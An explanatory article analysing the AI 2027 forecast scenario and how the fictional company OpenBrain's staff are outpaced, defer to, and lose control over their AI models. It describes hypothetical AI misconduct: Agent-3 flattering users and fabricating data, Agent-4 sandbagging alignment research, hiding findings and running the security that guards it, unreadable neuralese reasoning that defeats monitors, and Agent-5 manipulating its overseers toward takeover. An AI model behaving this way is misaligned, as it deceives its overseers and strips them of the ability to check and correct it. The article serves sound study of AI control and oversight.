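# The human employees of OpenBrain in the AI 2027 scenario

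## AI 2027 and its fictional company

AI 2027 is a forecast written as a story. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, as it builds AI models that take over its own research, and it describes what happens to the people who used to do that research. The AI Futures Project, a small nonprofit in Berkeley, California, published it on April 3, 2025. The project reports in *AI 2027: Media, Reactions, Criticism* that almost a million people visited the website in the first few weeks. Team members also gave a talk at OpenAI, one of the real companies trying to build models like those in the story.

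### Who wrote it, and how

The lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, worked on scenario planning at OpenAI as a governance researcher and left in 2024, calling for more openness from the leading AI companies. He is known as a forecaster largely for a 2021 blog post, "What 2026 Looks Like", in which he predicted chip export controls and $100 million training runs more than a year before ChatGPT's release. His co-authors are Eli Lifland, a competitive forecaster; Thomas Larsen, who had done safety research at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute; Romeo Dean, a Harvard computer science student; and the blogger Scott Alexander. Judging by the biographies on the AI Futures Project's *About Us* page, Kokotajlo is the only one of the project's researchers who had worked at a leading AI company, and he did not build models there.

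In an August 2026 interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland dated the first draft to early 2024, more than a year before publication. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) say they started from the present, wrote what they thought would happen in the next period, and repeated this until they reached an ending. They then discarded the draft and started again, many times. Alexander joined later and rewrote several drafts, including the final one, to make them livelier, and his co-authors credit him with the fun parts.

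The drafts of *AI 2027* drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and feedback from over 100 people, including dozens of experts in AI governance or technical work, according to the AI Futures Project's web edition. According to the project's other page, "more than a dozen" exercises informed the text and over 30 have been run in all, so the exact number is somewhat uncertain. In an exercise, 8 to 14 people spend four hours acting out the arrival of very capable AI. Past players include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, congressional staffers, and journalists.

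The exercises begin in April 2027 of the story, when an American company has just built an AI that writes code better than any human and China has stolen a copy. The AI Futures Project chose that starting point because it is the last moment in the story that feels to them anything like a robust prediction. The authors could therefore learn something from the exercises about how executives and officials might behave under pressure, but very little about whether AI will overtake human researchers, since the players take most of that as given.

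### What kind of forecast it is

AI 2027 aims for predictive accuracy, and its authors do not recommend most of what happens in the story. They considered 2027 the single most likely year for such AI to arrive (the mode), but their medians, the dates by which they thought it as likely as not to have arrived, were later. If a forecaster thinks AI could arrive soon but might also take decades, the long tail of late dates makes the median later than the mode.

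Kokotajlo's median for the takeoff in AI abilities slipped from 2027 to 2028 while the team was writing. Lifland's median for AI that beats people at everything was around 2031. In *Introducing AI 2027* (2025), Alexander suggested treating the scenario as an "80th percentile fast scenario" and admitted that the team kept 2027 partly because changing it would have been annoying. Many readers missed this. In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), the team corrected several newspapers on the point and conceded that it had not reported its old medians very prominently. The authors have revised their dates several times since.

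The AI Futures Project is much less confident about events after the end of 2026. Up to then, it mostly extended existing trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. From 2027 on, the AIs in the story speed up the research that produces the next AIs, and small errors compound. The pace of 2027 is roughly the group's median guess for how such a year would go once it started, but the group finds it plausible that events could run up to five times faster or slower, which would compress the year into ten weeks or stretch it over five years. Nearly everything that happens to OpenBrain's staff happens from 2027 on.

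The details deserve even less weight. Lifland told AXRP that the team gave its best guess on the large questions, such as whether the AIs end up with the wrong goals, and then filled in specifics that it knew were individually unlikely. He recalled giving a probability of perhaps 10 or 20 percent to the particular goals that the AIs develop in the story. It is therefore fairer to judge the scenario on its broad picture of what happens to the staff than on every memo and meeting.

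### OpenBrain

AI 2027 uses a fictional company, OpenBrain, to represent whichever American company leads the field, so as not to single out a real one. In late 2025 of the scenario, OpenBrain is building the largest datacenters in the world. It concentrates on AI that can speed up AI research, hoping to outpace both its American competitors and DeepCent, the scenario's fictional leading Chinese company. This strategy means that the first jobs OpenBrain sets out to automate are those of its own staff.

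*AI 2027* puts OpenBrain's rivals 3 to 9 months behind. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project judged its own estimate too high and put the real gap between the top American companies at 0 to 2 months. The difference matters for the staff because OpenBrain keeps its best models to itself for months at a time, which would be harder with competitors close behind.

In early 2026 OpenBrain's security is typical of a fast-growing technology company of about 3,000 people. It can stop low-priority attacks by capable hackers but not much more. About 5 percent of the staff work on security, and management mostly blocks them from adopting any policy that would slow the research. By January 2027 the company restricts knowledge of what its newest model can do to a small group called the silo. Kokotajlo and colleagues write in a footnote that the silo consists of 200 people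 from OpenBrain and 50 government officials. Of the 200, 140 work on making the models more capable and 10 on alignment, the problem of getting a model to have the goals its developer intends. If OpenBrain employs about 3,000 people by then, about 2,800 of them do not know what the newest model can do.

The models come in a numbered series:

- Agent-1, in use inside the company from late 2025, is a coding and research assistant, very fast on well-specified problems and bad at long ones.
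- Agent-2, in January 2027, comes close to the best human experts at designing and running experiments, and its training never stops.
- Agent-3, in March 2027, is a superhuman coder: it does every coding task in AI research as well as the best human engineer, but faster, and cheaply enough for OpenBrain to run many copies.
- Agent-4, in September 2027, meets the same standard for all the intellectual work of AI research, which makes it a superhuman AI researcher.
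- Agent-5, which Agent-4 designs in one of the two endings, grows into a superintelligence, far better than the best humans at every kind of thinking.

### Measuring the speedup

AI 2027 tracks the effect of these models with the AI R&D progress multiplier, which is how many times faster OpenBrain improves its algorithms with AI help than it would without it. In the scenario, the multiplier is 1.5 in early 2026, so OpenBrain makes as much progress in a week with AI as it would in 1.5 weeks without it.

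That week includes the hours spent waiting for experiments to finish as well as the thinking and coding, which keeps the multiplier far below what a count of AI workers would suggest. In March 2027 OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3. AI 2027 estimates that they equal 50,000 copies of the best human coder, each working at 30 times human speed, yet the multiplier only reaches 4. Because it covers the whole research process, the multiplier also differs from uplift, the speedup that AI gives to human engineers or researchers, which studies of real companies often measure for coding alone. A company could double its coding speed and see its research as a whole speed up by much less.

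The multiplier also leaves out gains from more computing power, which AI 2027 credits with about half of AI progress. When the multiplier reaches 10 in June 2027, AI 2027 estimates that overall progress is about five times faster than normal, because the half that comes from computing power has not sped up. The multiplier is also relative to the pace of human researchers. If they halve the cost of training a given model every year, a multiplier of 100 would bring the next halving in 3.65 days, but the AI Futures Project expects perhaps five to ten such halvings before the easy improvements run out.

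### Why the staff matter, and why they lose their grip

In 2027, OpenBrain runs short of compute, the computing power for training models, running them and doing experiments. By June, 6 percent of its compute is enough to run 250,000 copies of Agent-3, while experiments use 25 percent. Ideas and code have become easy to produce, but testing ideas still takes a lot of compute, so a great deal depends on picking the right tests.

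Research taste, the skill of choosing which questions and experiments are worth pursuing, is the last skill that keeps OpenBrain's human researchers useful. AI 2027 argues that it is hard to train into a model because there is little data to learn from and feedback comes slowly. A research direction may take months to prove itself, while a coding exercise can be finished in minutes. Agent-2 has the research taste of an OpenBrain scientist at the 25th percentile, so three quarters of the company's scientists still choose better than it does, but Agent-4 surpasses them all.

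The staff struggle to supervise OpenBrain's models partly because no one can look inside a model to check that its training worked. OpenBrain trains each model to memorize and reason about the Spec, a written statement of the goals and rules its models are meant to follow. (OpenAI has a real document of this kind, the Model Spec, and Anthropic has a constitution.) Staff can only watch how the model behaves, and a model that follows the rules because it shares them may behave just like one that follows them because it is being watched. In the story, the training rewards success at hard tasks far more than honesty, which the company can verify only in narrow areas. Agent-3 ends up telling people what they want to hear, and Agent-4 becomes adversarially misaligned, meaning it has goals other than OpenBrain's and knowingly works against the company to pursue them.

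The other idea is neuralese. The AI models of early 2025 worked through hard problems by writing out their reasoning in words, which researchers could read. But words carry little information. A token (a word or piece of a word) picked from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries log₂(100,000), or about 16.6, bits. Inside the model, the same step of reasoning exists as a list of several thousand numbers. In March 2027 OpenBrain starts feeding those lists straight back into the model, which may let it pass over 1,000 times more information from one step to the next. The model reasons better, but people can no longer read its reasoning. They have to ask it for a summary or try to interpret the numbers with weak tools.

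When AI 2027 was published, its authors knew of no leading company that used this technique in its best models, and they guessed that it would start to pay off by April 2027. AI 2027 also names some substitutes that would serve the same purpose in the plot, such as models that learn to hide messages in innocent-looking English. It says, however, that if the AIs that first automate research still reason in mostly honest English, misalignment would be much easier to notice and the story would be "importantly different and more optimistic". Much of what AI 2027 predicts about the staff therefore depends on this guess about how the AIs will reason.

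### The plot, and three claims about the staff

Through 2025 and 2026, AI agents improve steadily and OpenBrain's research speeds up. Early in 2027 China steals Agent-2, which turns a commercial race into a national one. Agent-3 takes over the coding, and by summer OpenBrain is in effect a large company of AIs with some human employees. In September the safety team finds signs that Agent-4 is sabotaging alignment research. Someone leaks the team's memo to *The New York Times*, and the government sets up an Oversight Committee of company leaders and officials, which has to decide in October whether to keep using Agent-4. The scenario has two endings, depending on that decision. In the race ending, the committee keeps using Agent-4, which builds a successor loyal to itself, and the AIs gradually gain control of companies and governments before killing nearly everyone in 2030. In the slowdown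 ending, OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down and goes back to models whose reasoning people can read. Humans stay in charge, but power rests with a committee of executives and officials. *AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project's 2026 sequel about what ought to happen instead, sums up the earlier prediction as extinction or an irreversible concentration of power.

The plot depends on three claims about the people at OpenBrain. The AIs outpace them until most of the staff have nothing useful to add. The employees defer to the AIs, first on research and later on company strategy and security. They also lose track of the research, so they could not say what their models are doing or why it works. These claims tend to be true together, but one can be true without the others. Engineers might fall far behind a model and still follow its work if it kept reasoning in plain English. A company that no longer understood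 the research might refuse to act on results it could not check, and accept slower progress. The race ending requires all three claims, since people who were merely slower than Agent-4 could still have read its plans and switched it off.

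## How the researchers are outpaced

In about 20 months, OpenBrain's researchers go from using an AI assistant to barely following what their AIs are doing. AI 2027 covers this in a few sentences per month, between longer passages about China, the White House and security, and doesn't follow any individual employee. Some of the detail comes from footnotes and supplements published alongside the story.

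### From assistant to team

The staff use little AI at first. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) estimates that OpenAI's internal use of AI for research in 2024 was about 16 minutes of generated output per employee per day, assuming 1,000 employees.

In early 2026 of the scenario, OpenBrain's staff work with Agent-1. It knows more facts than any person but is weak at long tasks, even simple ones such as beating a video game it has not played before. The AI Futures Project compares it to "a scatterbrained employee who thrives under careful management". People can still give it a lot of work, because they can usually split an eight-hour day into smaller tasks. In a footnote, AI 2027 predicts that Agent-1 will match top human experts who get eight hours on RE-Bench, a test of well-defined research engineering tasks.

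People at OpenBrain still decide what to do and break it into pieces, and the savvier ones automate the routine parts of their jobs. Improved versions of Agent-1 eventually double the pace of algorithmic progress. By late 2026, junior software engineers in the wider job market are in trouble, while people who know how to manage and check teams of AIs earn a great deal.

Agent-2 triples the pace of OpenBrain's algorithmic progress in January 2027, and in practice every OpenBrain researcher becomes the manager of an AI team. Since Agent-2 can design and run the experiments, the researchers mainly decide which ones are worth running. OpenBrain also updates the model every day, so the teams improve without any effort from their managers.

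OpenBrain also spends billions of dollars on people outside its research staff who record themselves solving long tasks, and it trains Agent-2 on the recordings. The AI Futures Project bases this figure on roughly 20,000 full-time workers at $100 an hour for 2,000 hours a year, or $4 billion. That workforce is more than six times the approximate size of OpenBrain. These workers are helping to remove the weakness at long tasks that made Agent-1 need so much managing.

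### Coding goes first

Agent-3 automates coding in March 2027. OpenBrain keeps its human engineers because they have skills that help in managing teams of Agent-3 copies, above all research taste. Agent-3 already has some advantages in research taste, since it knows the research literature and can easily produce many ideas, but AI 2027 judges that its weaknesses outweigh them.

*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) splits AI research into two activities. One is choosing experiments, which includes coming up with ideas, ranking them and interpreting the results. The other is coding, running and monitoring the experiments. In the intended division of labor, a superhuman coder takes over the second activity, and "elite human scientists" direct large teams of AI agents that carry out their research vision. An ordinary engineer who mostly implemented other people's ideas has lost that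 job and may not be good at choosing experiments.

OpenBrain also starts at once to automate the engineers' remaining job. Because coding now takes so little effort, it can quickly build training exercises for the skills Agent-3 lacks. In one kind of exercise, an Agent-3 copy gets a few hundred chips, an internet connection and some research challenges, and has to make progress together with a thousand other copies. This trains research taste and large-scale coordination, the two skills OpenBrain still needs from its human managers. The company keeps the engineers on to provide them until the training works.

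### The May dismissals

In May 2027, security becomes a reason to remove people. OpenBrain's staff work in an ordinary San Francisco office, go to parties and share houses with employees of other AI companies, and many of the company's algorithmic secrets are simple enough to pass on in conversation. OpenBrain's contract with the Department of Defense now requires anyone working on the company's models to get a security clearance within two months.

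Most employees get their clearances in time. Among the others, OpenBrain sidelines or fires some non-Americans, people with suspect political views, and people sympathetic to AI safety, who it fears might become whistleblowers. AI 2027 calls losing these people "only somewhat costly" because AI has already automated so much of the project. It does not say how many people leave.

The worry about spies has some basis in the scenario. *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025) assumes that the share of well-placed American staff leaking secrets to China peaks in 2026 at 1 percent of about 2,000 people, or some 20 leakers, either willing or coerced. One leaker, who is not a Chinese national, still gets through the security clearances and keeps passing secrets to Beijing until August, when the government wiretaps OpenBrain's employees. Removing the safety sympathizers does not prevent a leak either, since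 a whistleblower tells the press about Agent-4 in October.

The dismissals show how much bargaining power the staff have lost by this point. OpenBrain can fire good researchers over their opinions because the AIs make up for most of the lost work.

### June 2027

By June, most of the people at OpenBrain can no longer usefully contribute. Some do not realize this and harm the work by micromanaging their AI teams. *AI 2027* does not explain how micromanaging does harm, but it may slow the AIs down. If an AI thinks 30 times faster than a person, it could do 30 hours of human-speed thinking in each hour it spends waiting for a manager's decision. Other employees sit at their screens and watch the performance figures climb.

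The best human researchers still add value. They no longer write code, but the models have had trouble reproducing some of their research taste and planning ability. But many of their ideas are useless, because they know much less than the AIs about the current state of the research. When a researcher suggests an experiment, the AIs often reply at once with a report that they tested the idea in depth three weeks ago and found it unpromising. At June's progress multiplier of 10, those three weeks are worth about 30 weeks of progress at the old human pace.

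AI 2027 gives its most concrete picture of a good scientist being outpaced when a researcher proposes an idea and the AIs respond with a report saying they have already tested it and found it unpromising. The idea may have been sensible, but experiments are finished faster than anyone can read about them, so the researcher can't know what is left to try. The report is also hard to check. Already in April, people need several days to double-check what Agent-3 does in one, so a researcher who wants to keep up will usually have to defer to the AIs.

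These researchers go to bed each night and wake up to another week of progress, made mostly by the AIs. (This is a little loose, since at a multiplier of 10 a week of progress takes almost 17 hours, which is closer to a researcher's whole time away from work than to a night's sleep.) They work longer and longer hours and take shifts around the clock because the AIs never rest. They are burning themselves out, knowing that these are the last few months in which their labor matters.

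The copies of Agent-3 write, test and release code on their own. They run huge numbers of small experiments every day and report the results up the chain. The human researchers give high-level feedback and help with the few tasks where they still add a lot, but they spend most of their time trying to keep up with what the AIs produce. AI 2027 still estimates that research would slow by 50 percent without them.

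By June, the company of AIs inside OpenBrain has its own subdivisions and managers, and AIs do much of the managing. This is a bigger change for the staff than the jump in the multiplier, because managing AIs was the job every researcher moved into in January and the reason to keep the engineers in March.

### From July to September

In July, OpenBrain releases Agent-3-mini to the public. It costs a tenth as much as Agent-3 and is still better than the typical OpenBrain employee. Hiring of new programmers has nearly stopped across the industry, so an engineer who lost a job in the May dismissals would find it very hard to get a similar one, but consultants who help businesses adopt AI are doing better than ever.

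The multiplier reaches 25 in August. AI 2027 is almost silent about the researchers that month, apart from the wiretapping.

Agent-4 arrives in September. Its 300,000 copies run at about 50 times human speed, so about a year passes inside the AI corporation every week. The humans can barely keep up. AI 2027 compares their relationship with the AIs to the one between OpenBrain and its board of directors.

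AI 2027 compares OpenBrain's staff to a board of directors, an apt comparison that it does not develop. Directors have formal authority over a company and can replace its chief executive, but they meet only occasionally and learn most of what they know about the business from the managers they are meant to supervise. If OpenBrain's staff are in that position, they can still make the largest decisions, such as whether to keep Agent-4 running, but must rely largely on information prepared by Agent-4 or weaker AIs. The comparison somewhat understates the staff's disadvantage, because a director can usually understand the business after some study, whereas even Agent-3 cannot follow Agent-4's neuralese.

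People in the silo have also begun to say "Agent-4 did this" or "Agent-4 thinks that", meaning the whole collective of copies rather than one of them. AI 2027 defends this usage in a footnote and adopts it for the rest of the story, on the grounds that the copies are far more alike than the members of any human organization and have far fewer internal factions. For the staff, the AI teams they managed in January have in effect merged into a single very large colleague.

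### The numbers month by month

The table gives the figures from the story itself. The human jobs in the last column are a summary of the passages above.

| Month | Model | Copies | Speed compared with human thinking | AI R&D progress multiplier | What is left for the human researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 | Not given | Not given | 1.5 | Splitting work into small tasks and managing the assistant closely |
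| January 2027 | Agent-2 | Not given ("thousands" by March) | Not given | 3 | Managing an AI team and choosing experiments |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 | 200,000 | 30 times | 4 | Managing teams of AI coders and supplying research taste |
| June 2027 | Agent-3 | 250,000 | Not given | 10 | High-level feedback from the best researchers; very little for most others |
| August 2027 | Agent-3 | Not given | Not given | 25 | Not described |
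| September 2027 | Agent-4 | 300,000 | About 50 times | 50 | Broad oversight, like that of a board of directors |

In September, OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies of its AI at 50 times human thinking speed, equivalent to 15 million people thinking at normal speed. OpenBrain has roughly 3,000 staff, so there are about 5,000 of these human equivalents for every employee. The employees can't read fast enough to keep up. Dean treats 50 times human thinking speed as 500 words per second. At a normal reading speed of about 250 words a minute, a person would need two minutes to read one second of a single copy's thoughts, even if those thoughts were in English.

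The figure of 3,000 employees in this calculation is an approximation from early 2026 that AI 2027 never updates. It includes people who do no research, so the number of AI equivalents per researcher would be higher than 5,000. The calculation also covers only the amount of thinking, although each copy of Agent-4 thinks better than the best human researcher.

But this extra thinking makes algorithmic progress only about 50 times faster, because experiments still need scarce computing power. OpenBrain does not run more copies because, Dean reasons, giving AI researchers a larger share of the compute would leave too few chips for experiments. An employee in September therefore faces far more AI-written material than the multiplier of 50 suggests, though much of it presumably matters little to the final result. A good summary might convey most of what matters, if the staff could trust its author.

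The numbers should not be taken too literally, since they vary between and within the source documents. For March, the story's figures imply four copies of Agent-3 for each equivalent of a top human coder. A footnote to the same passage gives roughly eight, which would halve the workforce. *Compute Forecast* has the same multipliers of 4, 10 and 50 for the first three quarters of 2027, but with 300,000, 400,000 and 500,000 copies. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate a multiplier of 5 for a superhuman coder and 25 for a superhuman AI researcher, where the story has 4 in March and 50 in September. The staff are outpaced under all of these estimates. Even if the September estimate of the AI workforce were ten times too high, there would still be 500 human equivalents for each employee.

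### What the authors leave vague

OpenBrain's total headcount after early 2026 is unclear. *Security Forecast* gives a partial answer by estimating how many employees have access to a substantial share of the company's most valuable recent secrets. The number grows from about 1,000 in 2024 to about 2,000 in 2026, then falls to 200 in 2027 and about 100 by the end of that year. Dean attributes the drop to both firing people and cutting them off from information, but does not say how much each contributes. The 1,800 people who lose access could therefore be unemployed, or still at the company with less to do. If only the 200 with access are counted, the September calculation gives 75,000 human equivalents per person.

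The silo is also hard to reconcile with the rest of the account. In January, only its members know everything Agent-2 can do, yet every researcher manages a team of AIs. In May, "most employees" are still getting clearances to work on the models. These statements could all be true if many employees use the new models every day without knowing everything the models can do or how OpenBrain built them. In that case, secrecy would make much of the staff lose track of the research before the AIs became too fast or too clever to follow. The story never separates these two causes, although they have different remedies and a company could quickly reverse its own secrecy.

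It is unclear who gets laid off for having nothing left to do. The only dismissals in the story happen in May, for security reasons. The AI Futures Project has since adopted a milestone called the Automated Coder, the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Because the milestone is defined by which loss the company would prefer, a company could pass it without dismissing anyone, as OpenBrain seems to do in March 2027.

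OpenBrain might have good reasons to keep people on even after June. Salaries are small next to its other costs. At $1 million per employee, 3,000 people would cost $3 billion a year, while OpenBrain spends $40 billion on compute in 2026. An engineer who leaves can also carry secrets to a rival. But AI 2027 does not give these reasons, and the rest of the plot would work about as well if OpenBrain let most of its researchers go in July. At least some employees must remain in October, when the White House considers replacing the CEO and backs off after intense staff protests.

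The largest gap in AI 2027's account of the staff is the managers' daily work. AI 2027 says that people give feedback and try to keep up with the research, but not how many AIs each person manages, which decisions come to a human, or what happens when a manager says no. A footnote about AIs escaping from their datacenters says that escaped copies could act faster because they would no longer need human approval. Copies inside OpenBrain apparently do need approval for some things, but AI 2027 never lists them. How far the staff have been outpaced depends on what those things are. Researchers who had to approve every large experiment would have some control over the project even without understanding most of it, but they would have almost none if they only read reports afterward.

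## How the safety team and the leadership lose control

AI 2027 says more about OpenBrain's safety team and executives than about its ordinary researchers, because the team and executives have to decide whether to trust the AIs. They hand over control gradually. From April 2027 they accept more and more work that they can't check, and by September, when they have to decide what to do about Agent-4, it already runs much of the company.

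### Checking the work

In April the safety team tries to get Agent-3 to follow the Spec. The researchers can't set a model's goals directly, and they disagree about whether Agent-3 is trying to follow instructions, seeking whatever its training rewards, or doing something else. They have interesting evidence for each view but can't tell which is right.

The staff also have trouble judging whether Agent-3 is honest. It flatters its users, covers up failures and sometimes uses statistical tricks to make dull results look exciting. Early on it even makes up data. The staff see fewer of these incidents as honesty training continues, but they can't tell whether Agent-3 has become more honest or better at lying.

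Agent-3 passes honesty tests on well-defined machine learning tasks, but elsewhere it still tries to please. When staff ask about the AI race, it replies that there are serious theoretical concerns about current safety methods but that they seem to be working well in practice. The AI Futures Project explains that OpenBrain has in effect trained Agent-3 to agree with the company's optimism. An executive who consults it therefore hears the company's opinion from what looks like an independent expert.

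Checking Agent-3's research is also slow. If people needed three days to check each day of its work, they would get through only ten days' worth in a month. OpenBrain therefore has Agent-2 do most of the checking, and people look at only a small part of the output. This keeps the staff's workload manageable, but Agent-2 is less capable than Agent-3.

Each new model is harder to oversee. People can't read Agent-3's neuralese, and by September they rely on Agent-3 for reports about Agent-4, whose neuralese it can't read either. Copies of Agent-3 still review every line of code that Agent-4 writes. But the AI Futures Project estimates that if OpenBrain used 1 percent of its compute for monitors that need a tenth as much compute to run as Agent-4, they could cover only about a tenth of Agent-4's processing.

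OpenBrain's safety plan was to train a model to follow the Spec for the right reasons, verify that the training had worked, and then use the model to help align the next one. The training partly succeeds, since Agent-3 isn't plotting against anyone. The verification is inconclusive. Agent-3's behavior is consistent with successful training, but also with a model that will act differently when circumstances change or is biding its time. Without specific evidence for the worse explanations, most people in the silo believe the training worked, and OpenBrain starts using Agent-3 to align its successor.

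This is arguably a more important mistake than the later vote on Agent-4. In April OpenBrain still has a model that is unreliable but not hostile. If it had waited for clear verification results, it could have kept working on that model without risking a worse one.

### Learning to defer

Over the summer, OpenBrain's leaders also start to use Agent-3 for strategy. It suggests how to divide resources and advises them on managing the company's relationship with the government. People are skeptical of deferring to it at first, but this fades as Agent-3 finds ways to be useful and builds a strong record on short-term decisions.

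Leaders soon find out whether Agent-3's advice on a short-term decision was good. Its success there is much weaker evidence that its advice is good on decisions whose effects are hard to judge, and the AI Futures Project notes that Agent-3's habit of pleasing people makes it less helpful with those. But an executive who has done well by following its advice many times will probably find it harder to overrule Agent-3 the next time.

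By September, Agent-4 has significant control over OpenBrain's daily operations and handles its cybersecurity. Giving it the security work is understandable, because Agent-4 is a better hacker than any person and Chinese spies have infiltrated the company. But anyone who wants to investigate Agent-4 now has to use a network that Agent-4 guards.

### The attitudes behind the decisions

OpenBrain's managers say that they take safety concerns seriously, that a team is investigating and that current techniques seem to work well enough. They conclude that "the burden of proof is therefore on any naysayers". The doubters can't meet that burden because no one can look inside a model and read its goals. The same evidence would be a reason to stop if the company had to prove that its models were safe.

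When the staff notice bad behavior, they patch it. They can't tell whether a patch has fixed the cause or only removed one symptom, so a string of successful patches can make a model look safer than it is.

Secrecy limits who can take part in the debate. Safety researchers had worried for years about AI automating AI research, mainly because people would struggle to keep up and make the results safe. OpenBrain cites this danger as a reason not to inform the public. It had promised to share models with the UK's AI safety institute before deployment, but it defines deployment as release outside the company, so the British evaluators get no access to its internal models. Inside the company, the May dismissals have removed some of the employees most likely to object.

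Kokotajlo has since recommended that AI companies instead be open about "everything but the model weights" (the numbers that make up a trained model) so that outside groups can check their work, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). OpenBrain could in principle have done this without giving its models to China, but it would have revealed the research secrets that it fired people to protect.

The last pressure on the leaders is the race with DeepCent, which is only two months behind in September. The leaders believe a pause could give China the lead in AI and with it control over the future. The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a follow-up scenario, has two American competitors one month behind OpenBrain going into 2027. Leaders in that position would have even less time to investigate a warning before a rival caught up.

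### The memo and the leak

In September, Agent-3 reports signs that Agent-4 is holding back on some alignment research. Rough readings of Agent-4's internal activity also suggest that it thinks about deception and AI takeover more often than its work requires. Each finding alone could be one of the unexplained oddities that staff often see in AI models, but together they worry the alignment researchers, who circulate an internal memo arguing that Agent-4 may be working against the company.

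The safety team bases its case on warning signs from Agent-4 and on experiments with models the team deliberately made hostile. The experiments showed that OpenBrain's methods would not reliably detect or remove such hostility. Their colleagues reply that the tests and tools often give false alarms, and that even if Agent-4 is misaligned, it can't do much harm while Agent-3 watches it in a secure datacenter.

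The colleagues are right that no single finding proves anything. But the experiments weaken their position considerably by showing that staff should not expect stronger evidence even if Agent-4 is hostile. Their point about secure datacenters is also weak, because Agent-4 runs the security.

In a series of tense meetings, the safety team asks the leaders to suspend Agent-4 until the team can do more tests. The team wants to bring back Agent-3 and have it design a system that people can understand, even if the new system is less capable. The leaders are interested, but they consider the evidence circumstantial and worry about DeepCent.

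The AI Futures Project thinks it "very plausible" that a real company in OpenBrain's position would catch nothing, which makes the memo one of the luckier events in the story. The project is also unsure how much effort the leading company would put into looking, and says it could be significantly more or less than OpenBrain's.

When a whistleblower leaks the memo in October, the public hears of Agent-4 for the first time. Congress sends subpoenas to executives, administration officials and members of the alignment team. The White House, which has its own fears about misalignment, job losses and how powerful OpenBrain has become, expands its contract with the company to create the Oversight Committee.

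When the White House tries to replace OpenBrain's CEO with someone it trusts, employees protest and the White House backs down. This is the only time in the story that the staff act together. AI 2027 doesn't say why they protest, or whether any of them also demand a pause. Employees with that much influence might have been able to stop the company from using Agent-4, but in the story they never try.

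### The arguments and the vote

The concerned researchers ask the committee to stop all internal use of Agent-4. They argue that years of progress are happening in weeks, that Agent-4 may be misaligned and that the whole project depends on it. They say there is a serious chance of an AI takeover if OpenBrain keeps trusting it.

Other researchers join the executives on the opposite side. They argue that the evidence is inconclusive and that slowing down would sacrifice America's lead. The government could protect the lead only by sabotaging the Chinese project, probably with military strikes, or by negotiating a last-minute treaty, and they consider both extreme and unlikely.

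The CEO pretends to be neutral and offers a compromise in which OpenBrain would give Agent-4 more safety training and better monitoring while continuing at almost full speed. This concedes very little to the worried researchers, who complain that safety training and monitoring don't reliably work.

The committee votes 6–4 in both endings, to keep using Agent-4 in one and to slow down in the other. If the same ten people vote each time, the outcome depends on two of them changing their minds. In the slowdown ending, immense public pressure and the members' own fears decide the vote. The whistleblower's leak created that pressure, and so probably does more to change OpenBrain's course than the memo did inside the company.

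### The race ending

After the vote to continue, OpenBrain announces that it is adding safety measures, but its leaders settle for quick fixes, such as a change to the Spec and some retraining. These remove the warning signs that the safety team was relying on, while Agent-4 remains as misaligned as before and becomes more careful.

The worried researchers keep looking for ways to catch it. Copies of Agent-3 can quickly write the code for their experiments, but only about ten people can judge the results. They can't pass that job to Agent-3, because they don't trust it to tell a good solution from one that only looks good.

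When people ask Agent-4 to explain its research, it says the work is too complicated for them and gives needlessly confusing explanations. Some of the work really is too complicated, which makes the excuse hard to reject. The alignment team becomes more suspicious and writes more urgent memos, but the company is already ignoring many others.

In November, after some debate, OpenBrain starts using Agent-5 internally. Agent-5 has access to the company's email and Slack messages, and it becomes far better at office politics than any group of employees. It works out what would make the committee trust it more or stop the project, and it controls what kind of evidence the members see. The members are jubilant at what it offers and give it more autonomy.

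OpenBrain keeps its monitoring system, but most of the monitoring is done by Agent-2, which is by now far less capable than the newer models. Agent-5 costs less to run than Agent-3 or Agent-4, and managers find it hard to justify paying more for a worse model. People can still read all the code but don't understand it.

The AI Futures Project says the scenario's plot would still make sense if Agent-5 were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist. The committee already believes things are probably fine, nothing bad has happened since the vote, and China is close behind, so Agent-5 only needs to keep the members from changing their minds.

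By mid-2028, Agent-5 still needs permission for high-level decisions, but the people in charge almost always accept what it recommends. Skeptics object that superintelligent AIs wrote the arguments for their own safety. Others reply that the arguments are convincing and that the predicted disasters have not happened. By 2029, leaders and managers still do their jobs, but only as a formality.

In the ending, a grim version of human oversight remains after the AIs have killed nearly everyone. The AIs keep engineered, human-like creatures in office-like rooms, where the creatures look at readouts of the AIs' work all day and excitedly approve of everything.

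### The slowdown ending

If the committee votes to slow down, OpenBrain doesn't shut Agent-4 off at once, because the faction that wants speed remains strong. The company first cuts off the memory that Agent-4's copies share, so they have to send each other messages in English, which weaker models can read and search for lies.

OpenBrain also quickly vets several dozen outside alignment researchers and brings them into the project. According to the AI Futures Project, this quintuples the team's total expertise and reduces groupthink. If expertise is proportional to headcount, the newcomers outnumber the original team four to one, so 36 to 60 newcomers would mean an original team of 9 to 15 people.

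The footnotes are consistent with this. They list 10 alignment staff in the silo in January and about 10 in October, counting only people with at least a year's experience with the problems of superhuman AI. A few more such specialists work outside the silo, and many others inside it have trained or tested weaker models. The quintupling is right if it refers to specialists and about 40 people join.

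Ten people are 5 percent of the silo's 200 OpenBrain members, and in September there are 30,000 copies of Agent-4 for each of the ten. The silo has 200 OpenBrain members both before and after the company gets rid of its safety sympathizers in May, so either those people worked outside the silo or AI 2027 doesn't adjust the figure.

The enlarged team questions isolated copies of Agent-4 about its past research and catches them contradicting each other. The team concludes that Agent-4 has learned a great deal about how AI models work inside and has hidden it, including much that people could have understood. This finally persuades the leaders to shut Agent-4 down, though the AI Futures Project remarks that most people would have needed far less evidence. OpenBrain had AI lie detectors before the vote but ignored them because they gave so many false alarms. It now has better data for training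 one and enough experts to follow up on what it finds.

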